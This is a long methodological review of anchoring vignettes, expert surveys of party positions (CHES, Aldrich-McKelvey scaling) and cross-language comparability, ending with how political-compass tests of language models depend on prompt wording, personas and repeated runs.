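The woman scores 5 and the man 3. With $J$ vignettes there are $2J + 1$ possible scores. Respondents who give two parties the same number, or put them in an unexpected order, may have a range of corrected scores instead of a single one. King and colleagues therefore also offer a model that estimates the thresholds between answer categories and lets them vary with country, age, sex and education. The model costs less to use because only some respondents have to rate the vignettes.

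Both versions depend on two assumptions. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone understands each vignette the same way, apart from random error. *Response consistency* means that people use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for themselves. A respondent violates response consistency if he calls an imaginary party "extreme" for views he considers moderate in himself.

Vignette equivalence can fail in ways that researchers do not foresee. King and colleagues considered describing a healthy person as someone who can run 20 kilometres. In pretests in sub-Saharan Africa, some people thought that anyone who would consider running so far must be peculiar or mentally ill, and so less healthy than someone who could run only five. Political vignettes carry a similar risk. If a translator makes the centrist party sound more radical in Polish, Poles will rate it differently, and the correction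 will wrongly attribute the difference to how they use the rating scale.

Vignettes are common in health research, but their record there is discouraging. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both assumptions on older people in eight countries in Africa and Asia and found that neither held between countries. It is also hard to satisfy both at once. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* points out that more detail helps respondents understand a vignette in the same way, but also makes the imaginary person less like them, so they may judge that person by a different standard.

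### A ranking that correction reversed

King and colleagues' main example was political efficacy, people's sense of how much say they have in government. In 2002 they surveyed 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. Respondents chose one of five answers, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say", for themselves and for five imaginary people who lack clean drinking water. Alison is meant to have the most say, because she and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to deal with the problem and is about to win. Moses, who is meant to have the least, cannot vote, believes nobody in government cares, and "suffers in silence".

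The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, who had recently voted their long-ruling party out of office. In a standard model with controls for age, sex and education, China was 0.67 standard deviations higher than Mexico, but after the correction it was 0.36 lower. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents rated themselves below Moses. The Chinese respondents also used "little say" for a level of influence that Mexicans would have called "no say at all".

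King and colleagues had no independent measure of political efficacy to check their result against, but they did have one for eyesight. In a separate survey, people in China and Slovakia rated their own vision as about equally poor. An eye chart showed considerably worse vision in the Chinese sample, and so did the ratings after the researchers corrected them with vignettes.

The efficacy vignettes worked rather badly. In Lin and Lee's reanalysis, respondents put a typical pair in the expected order only 43 percent of the time, if ties count as failures. The reversal is convincing largely because it agrees with what was already known about Chinese and Mexican elections. Comparisons of left and right can rarely be checked against outside evidence in this way.

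### Nine countries and three imaginary parties

Lin and Lee applied the method to left and right in early 2020. They surveyed 18,051 people online, about 2,000 in each of France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Respondents placed three imaginary parties on a left-right scale from 0 to 10, and then placed themselves. The survey described each party's positions on regulation of the economy, redistribution, the size of government and cultural diversity. On all four issues, one party was furthest left, one was furthest right, and the third was in between.

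To measure how much nationality affected the placements, Lin and Lee split the rating that respondent $i$ in country $k$ gives to party $j$ into parts:

$$y_{kji} = \alpha + u_k + u_j + u_{jk} + e_{jki}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the overall average and $u_j$ is the difference that the party makes, which ought to be large. The term $u_k$ moves all the parties up or down in one country. The term $u_{jk}$ moves a particular party in a particular country, for example when respondents there use only the middle of the scale and squeeze the parties together. The last term, $e_{jki}$, covers individual differences. Each $u$ has a variance, and the ratio of country-related variance is

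$$R = \frac{\sigma_k^2 + \sigma_{jk}^2}{\sigma_j^2 + \sigma_k^2 + \sigma_{jk}^2}$$

A ratio near 0 means placements depend on the party described, and a ratio near 1 means they depend on the respondent's country. Lin and Lee leave out the individual variance because including it can make the effect of nationality look small even when it is large relative to the effect of party. If individuals accounted for 90 percent of all variance, parties for 5 percent and countries for 5 percent, nationality would matter as much as the party described. The ratio would be 0.5, but nationality's share of the total variance would be only 0.05.

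Lin and Lee also calculated the ratio for five earlier sets of vignettes:

| What respondents rated | Countries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Political efficacy | 2 | 0.903 |
| Left-right position (citizens) | 9 | 0.112 |
| Political interest, first survey | 3 | 0.069 |
| Extent of democracy | 19 | 0.054 |
| Political interest, second survey | 12 | 0.033 |
| Left-right position (experts on parties) | 26 | 0.011 |

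They conclude that differences in how respondents use the numbers affect the scale relatively little, at least in Western Europe, and that citizens do only slightly worse than experts. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second is generous because the citizens' ratio is ten times the experts'.

The ratio also has no agreed cut-off, and it depends on how different the vignettes are. More extreme parties would increase $\sigma_j^2$ and make the ratio smaller, even if people in each country used the scale exactly as before. Suppose the three parties average 3, 5 and 7. A ratio of 0.112 would then mean that a country's average placement of a party typically differs from the overall average by about 0.7 points. That is small compared with the four points between the left-wing and right-wing parties, but it is more than half the range of the countries' average *self*-placements, which ran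 from about 3.9 in Spain to 5.2 in Hungary and Poland.

The correction did not change the ranking of countries much. Most countries moved by two places or fewer, and none moved by more than three except Poland, which went from second most right-wing to sixth or seventh, depending on the method.

### Hungary and Poland

Lin and Lee then computed the ratio for every pair of countries and, for each country, averaged the ratios of the pairs that included it. Hungary and Poland clearly differed from the other seven. The difference was larger among people without a university education, so the online sample, which had too many graduates, probably understates it.

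Respondents in these two countries were also less likely to put the parties in the expected order. Allowing for ties, 74 percent of Swedes did so, compared with 51 percent of Hungarians and 47 percent of Poles. Random placement would give about 31 percent. Lin and Lee suggest that party history contributes to this. Left-wing parties in post-communist countries have often been conservative on economics, while right-wing populists in Poland and Hungary have won over many of the left's traditional voters.

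If this explanation is right, a party that is left-wing on all four issues is less familiar to Poles than to Swedes, and the two groups understood the vignettes differently. Vignette equivalence would then fail, and there would be no good reason to trust Poland's corrected position more than its original one. The vignettes did show that Poland is hard to compare with Western Europe, but they probably cannot make the two comparable.

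The survey's design also limits what it shows about Western Europe. Lin and Lee described the parties in terms of four policies before asking people about themselves, which encouraged everyone to think of left and right in the same terms. They did this to isolate how people use the numbers. But they add that their result may support earlier studies that compared ordinary self-placements, and the evidence doesn't go that far, because respondents in those studies had not read a definition first. The Dutch ranked sixth or seventh most right-wing of the nine publics in Eurobarometer surveys from around the same time, but third in Lin and Lee's survey. The descriptions may have caused some of that difference, though the samples differed too.

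### Thirty countries and cultural vignettes

Gere, Kollár and Stefkovics (2025), in *Who's left, who's right?*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They used telephone interviews with nationally representative samples totalling 30,000 people in 30 European countries. Respondents placed two imaginary people on the left-right scale, one described as culturally leftist and the other as culturally rightist. The order of the two, their average positions and the distance between them differed significantly from country to country. Gere and colleagues advise researchers who use the scale across Europe to correct for these differences, or at least acknowledge them.

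Adjusting the numbers can correct two of the three kinds of difference. If Danes put both individuals one point further right than Greeks do, a correction can move them back, and if Danes also put them further apart, it can shrink the distance. The third kind is more serious. If many people in one country think the supposed rightist is the more left-wing of the two, they disagree about what the words mean, which no adjustment can fix.

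The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lin and Lee's parties differed on three economic issues and one cultural one, so a respondent who did not associate cultural diversity with left or right could still place them by their economic positions. Gere and colleagues' respondents had only cultural information. People in different countries may associate economic positions with left and right more consistently than cultural ones. The experts in the table, who had the lowest ratio, placed imaginary parties on an *economic* left-right scale, according to *Anchoring the Experts*. But they were also political scientists, so their agreement cannot be attributed to the economic content alone.

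The choice of countries also matters. Seven of Lin and Lee's nine countries are in Western Europe, and the other two had the worst results. A sample of 30 European countries has to include many more from the east and south-east. With around 1,000 respondents per country, a modest difference can be statistically significant, while Lin and Lee's ratio measures how large the differences are, so both sets of findings could be true of the same data. A survey that gave the same people separate economic and cultural vignettes, in a wide range of countries, would show how much of the disagreement comes from content.

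### Economic and cultural views outside Western Europe

Lin and Lee could write a party that was left-wing on everything because left-wing positions go together in the countries they mainly had in mind. Enke (2020) finds that people's policy views correlate across domains in very similar ways throughout the Western world. This pattern is much less common elsewhere.

In *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017) examined World Values Survey data from 325,802 people interviewed between 1989 and 2014 in 99 countries across every inhabited continent. They used three measures of cultural views (sexual morality, immigration and women's place in the workforce) and two of economic views (social welfare and private or state ownership of business). Within each country, they calculated the correlation between each cultural measure and each economic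 measure, giving six correlations per country.

Within countries, right-wing views on different issues were more often negatively than positively correlated. Depending on the pair of issues, the correlation was significantly positive in 7 to 21 percent of countries and significantly negative in 34 to 58 percent. Negative correlations were most common between views on immigration and business ownership, where people more hostile to immigration tended to prefer state ownership. After controls for sex, age, education and income, four of the six relationships were negative overall and the other two were indistinguishable from zero.

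These results do not depend on citizens of different countries using the answer scale alike, since a correlation within a country stays the same if all its citizens shift their answers by a point. The correlations are very weak, though, averaging between −0.01 and −0.06. Malka and colleagues contrast people who want both cultural and economic protection with people who want freedom in both areas. This contrast fits some countries, but across the whole sample, economic and cultural views are more safely described as nearly unrelated. Rough measures, some of them single questions, probably made the correlations look weaker than they are.

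The protection-freedom pattern was stronger than the left-right one in post-communist countries, in poorer and more traditional societies, and among people with little interest in politics. Malka and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that people on low incomes tend both to want redistribution and to hold traditional views. The other is that people who strongly value security may want both the stability of traditional norms and the material protection of an active state, particularly where communist governments made economic equality the familiar ideology. On this account, left-right packages of views come from parties and the media, and people learn them by following politics.

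The association between views on sexual morality and business ownership varies widely among countries outside Europe. Zambia, Lebanon and Ecuador were near Norway at the positive end of the range, where moral conservatives are more favourable to private ownership. Iraq, Malaysia and Taiwan were near Belarus and Serbia at the negative end. A researcher therefore cannot assume that opinion in one Asian or African country is structured as it is in neighbouring countries.

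### Consequences for a two-axis test

A test with separate economic and social axes does not assume that economic and social views go together, so it describes people who mix left and right positions better than a single left-right scale does. A Bulgarian who wants state ownership of industry and strict limits on abortion would score as economically left and socially authoritarian on the Political Compass Test (PCT). On a single scale, her views might cancel out and make her look like a centrist.

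But each axis still combines several issues, and people's views on those issues may be only weakly related. Malka and colleagues built their welfare measure from two questions, one about income inequality and one about the government's responsibility to provide for people. Both clearly belong on an economic axis, yet the correlation between them within a national sample averaged only 0.22, and it was 0.08 in a sample one standard deviation below that average. In some countries, then, people's views on inequality barely predict whether they want the government to provide for them. An economic score there depends heavily on the choice of questions, and even configural invariance is in doubt.

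Items that touch on both economics and morality are also hard to score. The PCT's statement that people who refuse to work "should not expect society's support" concerns both welfare spending and a duty to work. The choice of axis matters little in countries where economic and moral conservatism go together, but where moral conservatives tend to be left-wing on economics, the test's author has to decide whether agreeing with the statement moves a traditionalist to the right or makes them more authoritarian. A choice that suits American or British respondents may misplace Romanian ones.

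The quadrants also have different political meanings in different countries. In Sweden or the United States, someone who is economically left and socially libertarian fits a familiar political camp. In much of post-communist Europe this combination is less common, because supporters of redistribution there tend to be more traditional than its opponents. Someone at (−5, −5) may thus be a typical left-wing voter in Sweden, while someone with the same opinions in a post-communist country may have no obvious party to vote for.

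## How experts' placements of parties are put on one scale

Researchers can establish political parties' positions from their programmes, voting records and often years in government, without relying on quiz answers. This makes parties an attractive outside reference for a language model's score. Suppose a model's answers are closest to one party when the questions are in Swedish and to another when they are in Polish. If researchers know how far apart the two parties are, they have some idea of how far the model's position shifts between the languages.

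Comparing parties across countries requires a number for each party's position, which researchers often get from political scientists who know the country. The names of party families are too crude for this comparison. *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe* (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025) shows that radical right parties differ widely on economic policy. Spain's Vox and Germany's AfD are on the economic right, while Poland's Law and Justice and Hungary's Fidesz lean left.

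But a 5 for a Swedish party may not mean the same thing as a 5 for a Polish one. High taxes and extensive public services are normal in Sweden, so a Swedish expert may regard a party that accepts them as centrist, while a Polish expert might put the same programme at 3. In *A Global Scale of Economic Left-Right Party Positions* (de la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues, 2025), Danish experts placed an imaginary party that wants small government and low taxes further right than experts elsewhere did, probably because they live with a generous welfare state.

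### The Chapel Hill survey and the alternatives

The Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES) asks political scientists to place the leadership of each party in the country they study. It began in 1999. In its seventh wave, in 2024, 609 experts placed 279 parties in 31 countries, with about 20 experts per country. The countries are all the members of the European Union except Luxembourg, plus Iceland, Norway, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Kingdom.

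The economic scale covers taxes, redistribution and the government's role in the economy, and runs from 0 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right). CHES measures cultural politics on the GAL-TAN dimension, which runs from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. Experts also rate parties' support for European integration and their positions on policies such as immigration. The 2024 wave added questions on whether parties want independent courts and limits on executive power.

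A party's position on one scale can be a poor predictor of its position on another. Rovny and colleagues report that by 2024 the correlation between parties' economic positions and their support for European integration was effectively zero. A model could therefore match a party closely on economics but disagree with it about European integration.

The main alternative to asking experts is to code what parties write. The Comparative Manifesto Project does this for election manifestos from many industrialised democracies, with data going back to the years after the Second World War, long before CHES. But manifestos are campaign documents, and a party that is divided on an issue may leave it out. Each coder also works on one country, so coders' judgements may diverge just as experts' ratings do. *The European Common Space*, by Bakker, Jolly and colleagues, estimated parties' economic positions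 from CHES. These estimates correlated at 0.85 with voters' placements of the same parties, but at only 0.51 with the manifesto project's left-right score.

Other sources cover more of the world. V-Party and the Global Party Survey collect expert ratings far beyond Europe, and another project has scaled more than 2,000 parties by the ideological labels that English Wikipedia gives them. Placements from these sources may be less comparable, though, because researchers have done little systematic testing of economic placements outside Europe.

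### A shift and a stretch

In 1977 John Aldrich and Richard McKelvey proposed a model of how people rate politicians. They were using surveys in which Americans placed presidential candidates on an ideological scale, and they suspected that people on the far left placed candidates too far right and people on the far right placed them too far left. In their model, a rating is the rater's shift, plus the rater's stretch times the true position, plus error. For rater $i$ and party $j$,

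$$Y_{ij} = \alpha_i + \beta_i X_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the shift, $\beta$ is the stretch and $X$ is the party's true position. A rater with a positive shift places every party too far right. A rater with a stretch of 1.2 exaggerates the distances between parties by a fifth, and one with a stretch of 0.8 shrinks them by a fifth. A researcher can undo the distortion by subtracting the shift from the rating and dividing the result by the stretch.

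This is the factor model with experts in place of items. Each expert has an intercept and a loading, and each party has a latent position. If the average intercept or loading differs between Swedish and Polish experts, that is differential item functioning.

In this model, a party's "true position" is the one that best reconciles the ratings of different experts. If experts everywhere overestimated how left-wing communist parties are, the model's "true positions" for those parties would also be too far left.

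### Why countries need a bridge

CHES experts rate only the parties of the country they study. If researchers combine the Swedish and Polish data, half of the possible ratings of real parties are missing:

| | Swedish parties | Polish parties | Vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish experts | rated | – | rated |
| Polish experts | – | rated | rated |

Only the last column connects the two rows. Without it, the predicted ratings stay the same if every Polish party moves to the right and each Polish expert's shift falls to match, or if the distances between Polish parties double and each Polish expert's stretch halves. The same problem arises with a questionnaire in which every item shifts in the same way. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the ratings whether Polish parties are further right than Swedish ones, or further apart, however many experts take part.

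A bridge is something that both groups rate. CHES uses anchoring vignettes as bridges, and experts in every country place them on the same scale as the real parties.

Suppose experts in country A rate two vignettes 3 and 7, and experts in country B rate them 4 and 8. The experts in B rate each vignette one point higher, but the two vignettes are four points apart in both countries. The experts in B therefore have a higher shift and the same stretch, so a party rated 5 in A corresponds to one rated 6 in B.

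If the experts in B had instead rated the vignettes 4 and 6, they would be using half as much of the scale as the experts in A for the same difference. A party rated 5 in A is halfway between the vignettes and would correspond to a 5 in B. A party rated 9 in A would correspond to a 7 in B.

Two vignettes are enough to estimate a shift and a stretch, but a third is needed to detect a faulty vignette, because a straight line fits any two points. In the first example, if experts in A rate the third vignette 5, experts in B should rate it about 6. If experts in B rate it 4.5 instead, no combination of shift and stretch fits all three ratings, and at least one of the descriptions probably means something different in B.

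### The Bayesian version

Aldrich and McKelvey's original method requires every rater to rate every party, and it produces no margins of error. Christopher Hare and colleagues published a Bayesian version in 2015 that removes both limitations. The researcher chooses a prior distribution for each unknown quantity, which describes the values considered plausible before seeing any ratings. A computer then draws thousands of combinations of party positions and raters' shifts and stretches that are consistent with both the priors and the ratings. The average of a party's draws is its estimated position, and their spread measures the uncertainty. The model skips missing ratings, so parties with few ratings get wider margins of error.

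In their global study, de la Cerda and colleagues let the shifts and stretches take almost any value. They required the left-wing vignette to lie between −1.3 and −1.2 and the right-wing one between 1.2 and 1.3. This fixes the scale's direction, zero point and unit, which the ratings alone don't determine. They also allowed for some experts being less precise than others and some parties being harder to place.

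A hierarchical variant assumes that the experts' shifts and stretches come from a common distribution, which pulls the estimates for unusual experts toward the average. This pooling makes the model less sensitive to random error in a single expert's ratings, but it may hide real differences in how experts use the scale. De la Cerda and colleagues were looking for such differences, so they relied on the version without pooling. The choice hardly affected the parties' positions, which correlated at 0.996 or higher between versions.

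### Two rounds of tests in Europe

CHES first included vignettes in 2010, for the economic scale only. They described three imaginary parties. The first wanted active regulation and steeply progressive taxes, and the second wanted small government and privatisation. The third valued a safety net but preferred spending cuts to new taxes, which put it on the moderate right. *Anchoring the Experts* found that experts across Europe ordered the three very consistently, with limited differences between countries. Nearly 89 percent of the experts put them in exactly the expected order. The exception was Greece, where experts on average placed the moderate and small-government parties at the same point.

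Bakker and colleagues then used these vignettes as bridges to put 118 parties from 14 countries in a "common space". They left out Greece and any party that fewer than eight experts had rated. Their method, blackbox scaling, is related to the Aldrich-McKelvey model and can handle missing ratings and more than one dimension. The first dimension accounted for about 87 percent of the variance in the placements and was clearly economic left-right. The second added 6 percent and seemed to reflect disagreement among experts, some of whom had placed the British National Party and Austria's Freedom Party at 0 on the economic scale while others had placed them at 10.

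Bakker and colleagues concluded that the economic dimension "travels well" across Europe. This is probably right, but some of the evidence is weak. They treated the correct ordering of the vignettes as proof that experts understood them in the same way. Yet experts in two countries could place the middle party two points apart and still both rank it in the middle. The researchers also compared the order of parties within each country before and after the correction, and found it largely unchanged. That is reassuring about the method, but it cannot rule out a shift shared by all of a country's experts, because such a shift would not change the order of that country's parties.

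The 2014 wave added vignettes for GAL-TAN and European integration. Bakker, Jolly and Polk (2022), in *Analyzing the Cross-National Comparability of Party Positions*, applied the Bayesian model to 249 parties and 333 experts. They found that 97.6 percent of experts ordered the GAL-TAN vignettes correctly, and that the model's correction changed the ranking of parties less on this scale than on the other two. The researchers had expected GAL-TAN to be the hardest scale to compare across countries, because the main cultural issues differ from country to country. On all three scales, the raw and corrected positions correlated at 0.97 to 0.99.

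The GAL-TAN result contrasts with the surveys of citizens, who disagreed across Europe about which of two imaginary people was the cultural leftist. One likely reason is that the citizens had to decide whether a cultural view was "left" or "right", while the experts had a separate scale for cultural views and knew what its ends stood for. However, the vignettes do not show that positions on different cultural issues go together in the same way everywhere, because experts in two countries can agree on where to put a party that is traditional on every issue even if one of the countries has no such party.

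European integration was the most vulnerable scale. Ninety percent of experts ordered its vignettes correctly, and the correction moved more parties a long way in the ranking than on the other scales, mostly on the pro-European side. Christian Democrats moved the most. Bakker and colleagues tentatively suggest that experts may rate these parties partly on their historical role in building the European Union. On this scale and on GAL-TAN, parties with fewer expert ratings also tended to change rank more, so some of the movement may be noise.

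### From Europe to the United States

American parties are a harder test because the whole party system may be to the right of Europe's on economics. If American experts judge parties by American standards, they may place a Democrat who would be a centrist in Germany well to the left.

Experts who rate parties in more than one country can link the countries' scales. For example, a political scientist who lives in the United States and studies Germany can rate the parties of both, which fills in some of the missing ratings. Researchers have compared such transatlantic experts with vignettes and found that the experts can serve as valid bridges between scales. This works only if the expert uses the scale in the same way for both countries. If she judges Democrats by American standards and Social Democrats by German ones, her ratings do not connect the two scales.

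Vignettes avoid that problem, but experts in different regions have placed the same vignette differently. One vignette in the surveys that de la Cerda and colleagues combined describes an imaginary centrist party that "advocates welfare policies within a market economy" and supports social investment in education and health. North American experts, especially those in the United States, placed this party considerably further left than experts elsewhere did. They placed the left-wing vignette only slightly further left, and de la Cerda and colleagues report no similar shift for the right-wing one.

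A shift and a stretch cannot produce this pattern, because they would move the middle vignette by an amount between the movements of the other two. American experts may have understood the description differently. In American politics, "welfare" often means cash assistance for the poor, so a party that advocates it sounds more left-wing than it would in Sweden. If the experts read the word this way, vignette equivalence does not hold for this party, and the correction partly treats a difference in vocabulary as a difference in how American experts use the scale.

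The model estimates that American experts place parties too far left, so it moves the American parties to the right. Joe Biden and the Democrats in Congress move more than the Republicans. Some of this movement may be justified, but the parties may end up too far right. The corrected position of the Democrats is no more certain than the reading of that one description.

### The global economic scale

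The widest test so far combines CHES surveys of Europe (2019), the United States (2020), Latin America and Australia (2021), Israel (2022) and Canada (2023). It covers 434 parties in 48 countries. Of the 735 experts, only eight put the vignettes in the wrong order. De la Cerda and colleagues excluded these eight and another 61 who had rated too few parties or no vignettes, which left 666. By comparison, about half of the Polish and Hungarian citizens in Lin and Lee's survey failed to order three imaginary parties correctly.

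The raw and corrected positions had a very high correlation of 0.992, but this still allows a typical difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation. De la Cerda and colleagues rescaled both sets to run from 0 to 1 and found an average difference of 0.022. For 95 percent of parties, the two positions differed by no more than 0.057. The largest difference was 0.099, or about one point on a ten-point scale. Differences tended to be larger for parties near the centre and for those on which experts disagreed.

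The regional distortions were small but systematic:

| Region | Distortion | Estimate | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | shift | 0.09 | parties too far right |
| North America | shift | −0.14 | parties too far left |
| Israel | stretch | 1.17 | parties too far apart |
| Australia | stretch | 0.95 | parties too close together |

The Latin American and North American shifts differ by 0.23, more than a quarter of the corrected positions' standard deviation of 0.81. If the vignettes correctly measure how experts use the scale differently, comparing raw scores for Brazil's Workers' Party and the Democrats would therefore make the Democrats look too left-wing relative to the Workers' Party.

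Individual experts also differ. Those on the right place parties slightly further left than those on the left do, as Aldrich and McKelvey would have expected, but the predicted difference between experts at opposite ends of the spectrum is only 0.15. The study concludes that perceptions differ much more between regions than within them, citing a mean square for the shift of 0.689 between regions and 0.052 within them. These figures are not directly comparable, because the between-region figure appears to be multiplied by the number of experts in each region, as is usual in an analysis of variance. Regional averages so close together could not otherwise produce it. The within-region figure implies a standard deviation of about 0.23 among experts in the same region, which is as large as the gap between Latin America and North America.

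The advice to take more care with comparisons between regions is still sound. Each country has 14 experts on average, so averaging their ratings largely cancels out individual quirks, but it does not remove a shift that most experts in a region share.

For most purposes, raw CHES scores are good enough to compare parties' economic positions within Europe or within Latin America. The corrected scores are better for comparisons between regions, though the reservation about the United States still applies. How much error is acceptable depends on the question. A shift of 0.14 does not matter when distinguishing a communist party from a free-market one, but it could reverse the order of two centre-left parties.

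### What a common party scale leaves unsolved

The strongest evidence is for experts' placements of parties on the economic left-right dimension. The vignette tests for GAL-TAN cover only European Union countries, and de la Cerda and colleagues say that other dimensions need their own vignettes. Even when experts agree, voters may see the parties differently. A Polish voter may think of Law and Justice as right-wing because of its position on abortion, even though experts put its economic policies on the left.

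The 48 countries also include none in Africa or in South, East or Southeast Asia. A researcher who tests a chatbot in Hindi, Indonesian or Swahili can find party placements in the global surveys, but the vignette tests provide no evidence that a 5 for an Indian party means the same as a 5 for a German party.

Even where party positions are comparable across countries, a language model's questionnaire answers may not be comparable across languages. The vignettes correct for differences in how experts use a ten-point scale, but not for how translating an item on taxes into Polish affects a model's answer. If the translation alone changes which Polish party the model is closest to, even an accurate measure of the distance between the Swedish and Polish parties will give a precise but false estimate of how far the model's position shifts between the two languages. The same caution applies to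 studies that place models directly in the CHES space.

The language of a prompt does not identify a party system. A question in Spanish could come from Spain, Mexico or Peru, and the party nearest to the model will depend on which country's parties the researcher includes. The researcher can compare parties from these countries on the global scale, but still has to decide which country the question is about.

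## Whether models' answers have a structure that can be compared

A factor model works from differences between respondents, so it needs many rows of data. Surveys of citizens and experts supply one row per person, but a language model that answers the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test (PCT) once supplies only a single row, which is not enough to estimate a loading. Researchers have to choose how to get more rows, and that choice determines what the factors describe. Sühr and colleagues noted that the field had not settled whether a model is an individual whose answers vary a little, or a population from which each prompt draws one member.

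### Who is the respondent?

One option is to treat models as a population, so that the variance comes from differences between models. If the models that oppose tax cuts also tend to favour regulation, factor analysis will find an economic dimension, and its loadings will show which items separate the models. This suits most audits, which make claims about how models answer by default. But the dimension may not be one that separates human voters, and few models are available.

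Models are also related, because two models from one developer usually share training data and methods, and many small open models are retrained versions of the same few base models. Ten related models therefore provide much less information than ten unrelated models. In a very small set, a single model can determine the apparent structure. Levy Yeyati and colleagues report PCT coordinates for five models, from which the correlation between economic and social scores can be calculated. It is 0.26 in English and 0.97 in French, but the French correlation falls to 0.05 when GPT-3.5 is excluded.

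Another option is to run one model many times. Here the variance is mostly randomness in the model's output, and it may contain no structure at all. Write the answer to item $j$ in run $r$ as

$$y_{jr} = \mu_j + e_{jr}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the model's average answer to that item. Levy Yeyati and colleagues put each item in a separate conversation, as many researchers do. Nothing then connects the random part of one answer with the random part of another, except that the researcher filed both under "run 3". The expected correlation between items is zero, and a factor analysis has nothing to find, however coherent the model's politics may be. If all the items share one conversation, correlations can appear, but they may only mean that the model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written.

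Rewording the prompt adds a different kind of variance. If one wording makes a model more likely to agree with every statement, its agreement scores will rise together, and the resulting factor will reflect sensitivity to the wording.

Repeated runs can also make a study look larger than it is. If $n$ models each answer $m$ times, and runs of the same model correlate at $\rho$, the effective number of respondents is roughly

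$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 25 models, 30 runs each and a correlation of 0.9 between runs of the same model, the 750 rows carry about as much information as 28 independent respondents. To account for this, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave each run less weight so that every model counted once. Contreras also refitted the factor model 17 times, leaving out one developer each time. Most of the structure stayed the same, but the verbosity factor changed considerably when OpenAI's four models were left out.

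The last option is to have one model answer as many different people, each described in the prompt, such as a middle-aged nurse who likes hiking. This produces as much variance as a researcher needs, and *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* used it to collect millions of PCT responses. But the variance comes from the persona descriptions, so the factors reflect which opinions the model associates with which kinds of people. A model could reproduce the structure of French public opinion perfectly and still lean left when it answers without a persona.

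Results from personas do not carry over reliably to a model's default answers. Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave their five models political identities from Argentina, including Peronist and libertarian. Qwen-2.5 showed no robust difference between languages by default, but it did under four of the five identities. Mistral Large showed robust differences by default that did not appear under the identities. A test could therefore be invariant for a model's personas but not for the default model that people use.

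### Stability in one language

Comparing structure across languages makes little sense if a model's answers change with trivial rewording in one language. Röttger and colleagues examined this in English in January 2024, with the models' randomness switched off. They first tested instructions that force a model to choose an option. When forced, the two GPT-3.5 versions gave valid answers to at least 81 percent of the Political Compass Test (PCT) items, while two versions of GPT-4 still gave almost none. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt said that the user would lose their job if the model didn't choose.

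Forcing a model to pick an option also changes what researchers measure. In a sample of 100 answers that did not pick an option, 63 set out arguments on both sides and only 6 refused outright. If a model's normal answer is a balanced summary, its forced choice is weak evidence of what users will read.

The researchers then worded the question in ten equivalent ways, such as asking for the model's "view" instead of its "thoughts". GPT-3.5 agreed under one of these two wordings that sex outside marriage is usually immoral, and disagreed under the other. It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 items, and a Mistral model did so on 14. Yet both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings. Adding up dozens of items hides many reversals, so a stable quadrant is weak evidence that the items work. The reversals can still affect a factor analysis, because it depends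 on the individual answers.

These models are now old. The 25 newer models in Contreras's study had very similar factor scores from one run to the next, with correlations of at least 0.965. But when Contreras measured the same tendencies with short scenarios instead of direct statements, the models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found a similar contrast in a small Llama model. Prompt wording significantly changed both PCT scores, while temperature, which controls randomness, did not. Despite the title, the published comparisons of these settings are analyses of variance, in which the "factors" are features of the experiment. These comparisons don't show whether the economic items measure one latent variable.

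*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) splits the variance of a PCT coordinate into three parts: randomness in the answers, the effects of features that the researchers vary, and a residual. This helps researchers decide how far to trust a coordinate, but even a perfectly stable coordinate can combine unrelated items.

### Two questionnaires, two rankings

Faulborn and colleagues tested more prompts and compared two questionnaires. They gave 11 models 89 statements from the PCT and the World Values Survey. Each statement appeared in its original form, in a paraphrase and in a version with the opposite political meaning. They combined each form with ten prompt openings and ran each combination three times, which produced 88,110 responses, nearly all of them free text. A trained classifier labelled each response as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. The researchers discarded about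 a third of the data because the classifier was not confident enough.

For the statements on each political side, they subtracted the share of disagreement from the share of agreement. The bias score is then

$$\text{bias} = \frac{B_{\text{right}} - B_{\text{left}}}{2}$$

The total score runs from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. A model that agrees with 80 percent of the statements on each side and disagrees with the rest scores 0.6 for each side and 0 in total, so a general tendency to agree cancels out.

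No model was clearly on the right. Models trained to follow instructions were further left than their base models, which were mostly near zero. GPT-4 was close to the centre and GPT-3.5 was well to the left. The base models were so unstable that one Llama 2 model looked moderately left-wing when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when asked to "please respond".

Compared with the World Values Survey items, the PCT exaggerated GPT-3.5's overall bias and the cultural bias of a Llama model and two Mistral models. The questionnaires also ranked the eleven models differently, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.60 on the cultural dimension and 0.71 on the economic one. Assuming no ties, this means that 11 of the 55 pairs of models changed order on the cultural dimension and 8 on the economic one.

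Calling the results "exaggerated" assumes that the World Values Survey items are closer to the truth. Their far better documentation is a good reason to prefer them, but the comparison only shows that the questionnaires disagree. Surveys of citizens have found that even World Values Survey items on the same economic topic can be weakly related. Faulborn and colleagues also used their own judgment to classify statements as left-wing or right-wing and as economic or cultural, and did not test whether the models' answers grouped that way.

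### Personality tests that failed before the first step

The earliest structural tests of models concern personality. In work first posted in 2023, Sühr and colleagues began by checking whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 tend to agree with statements regardless of content. Personality questionnaires include opposites, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted", so a respondent who agrees with everything gives contradictory answers. On a five-point scale, the average tendency to agree was close to zero among just over a million people who had taken one such test online, but 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models.

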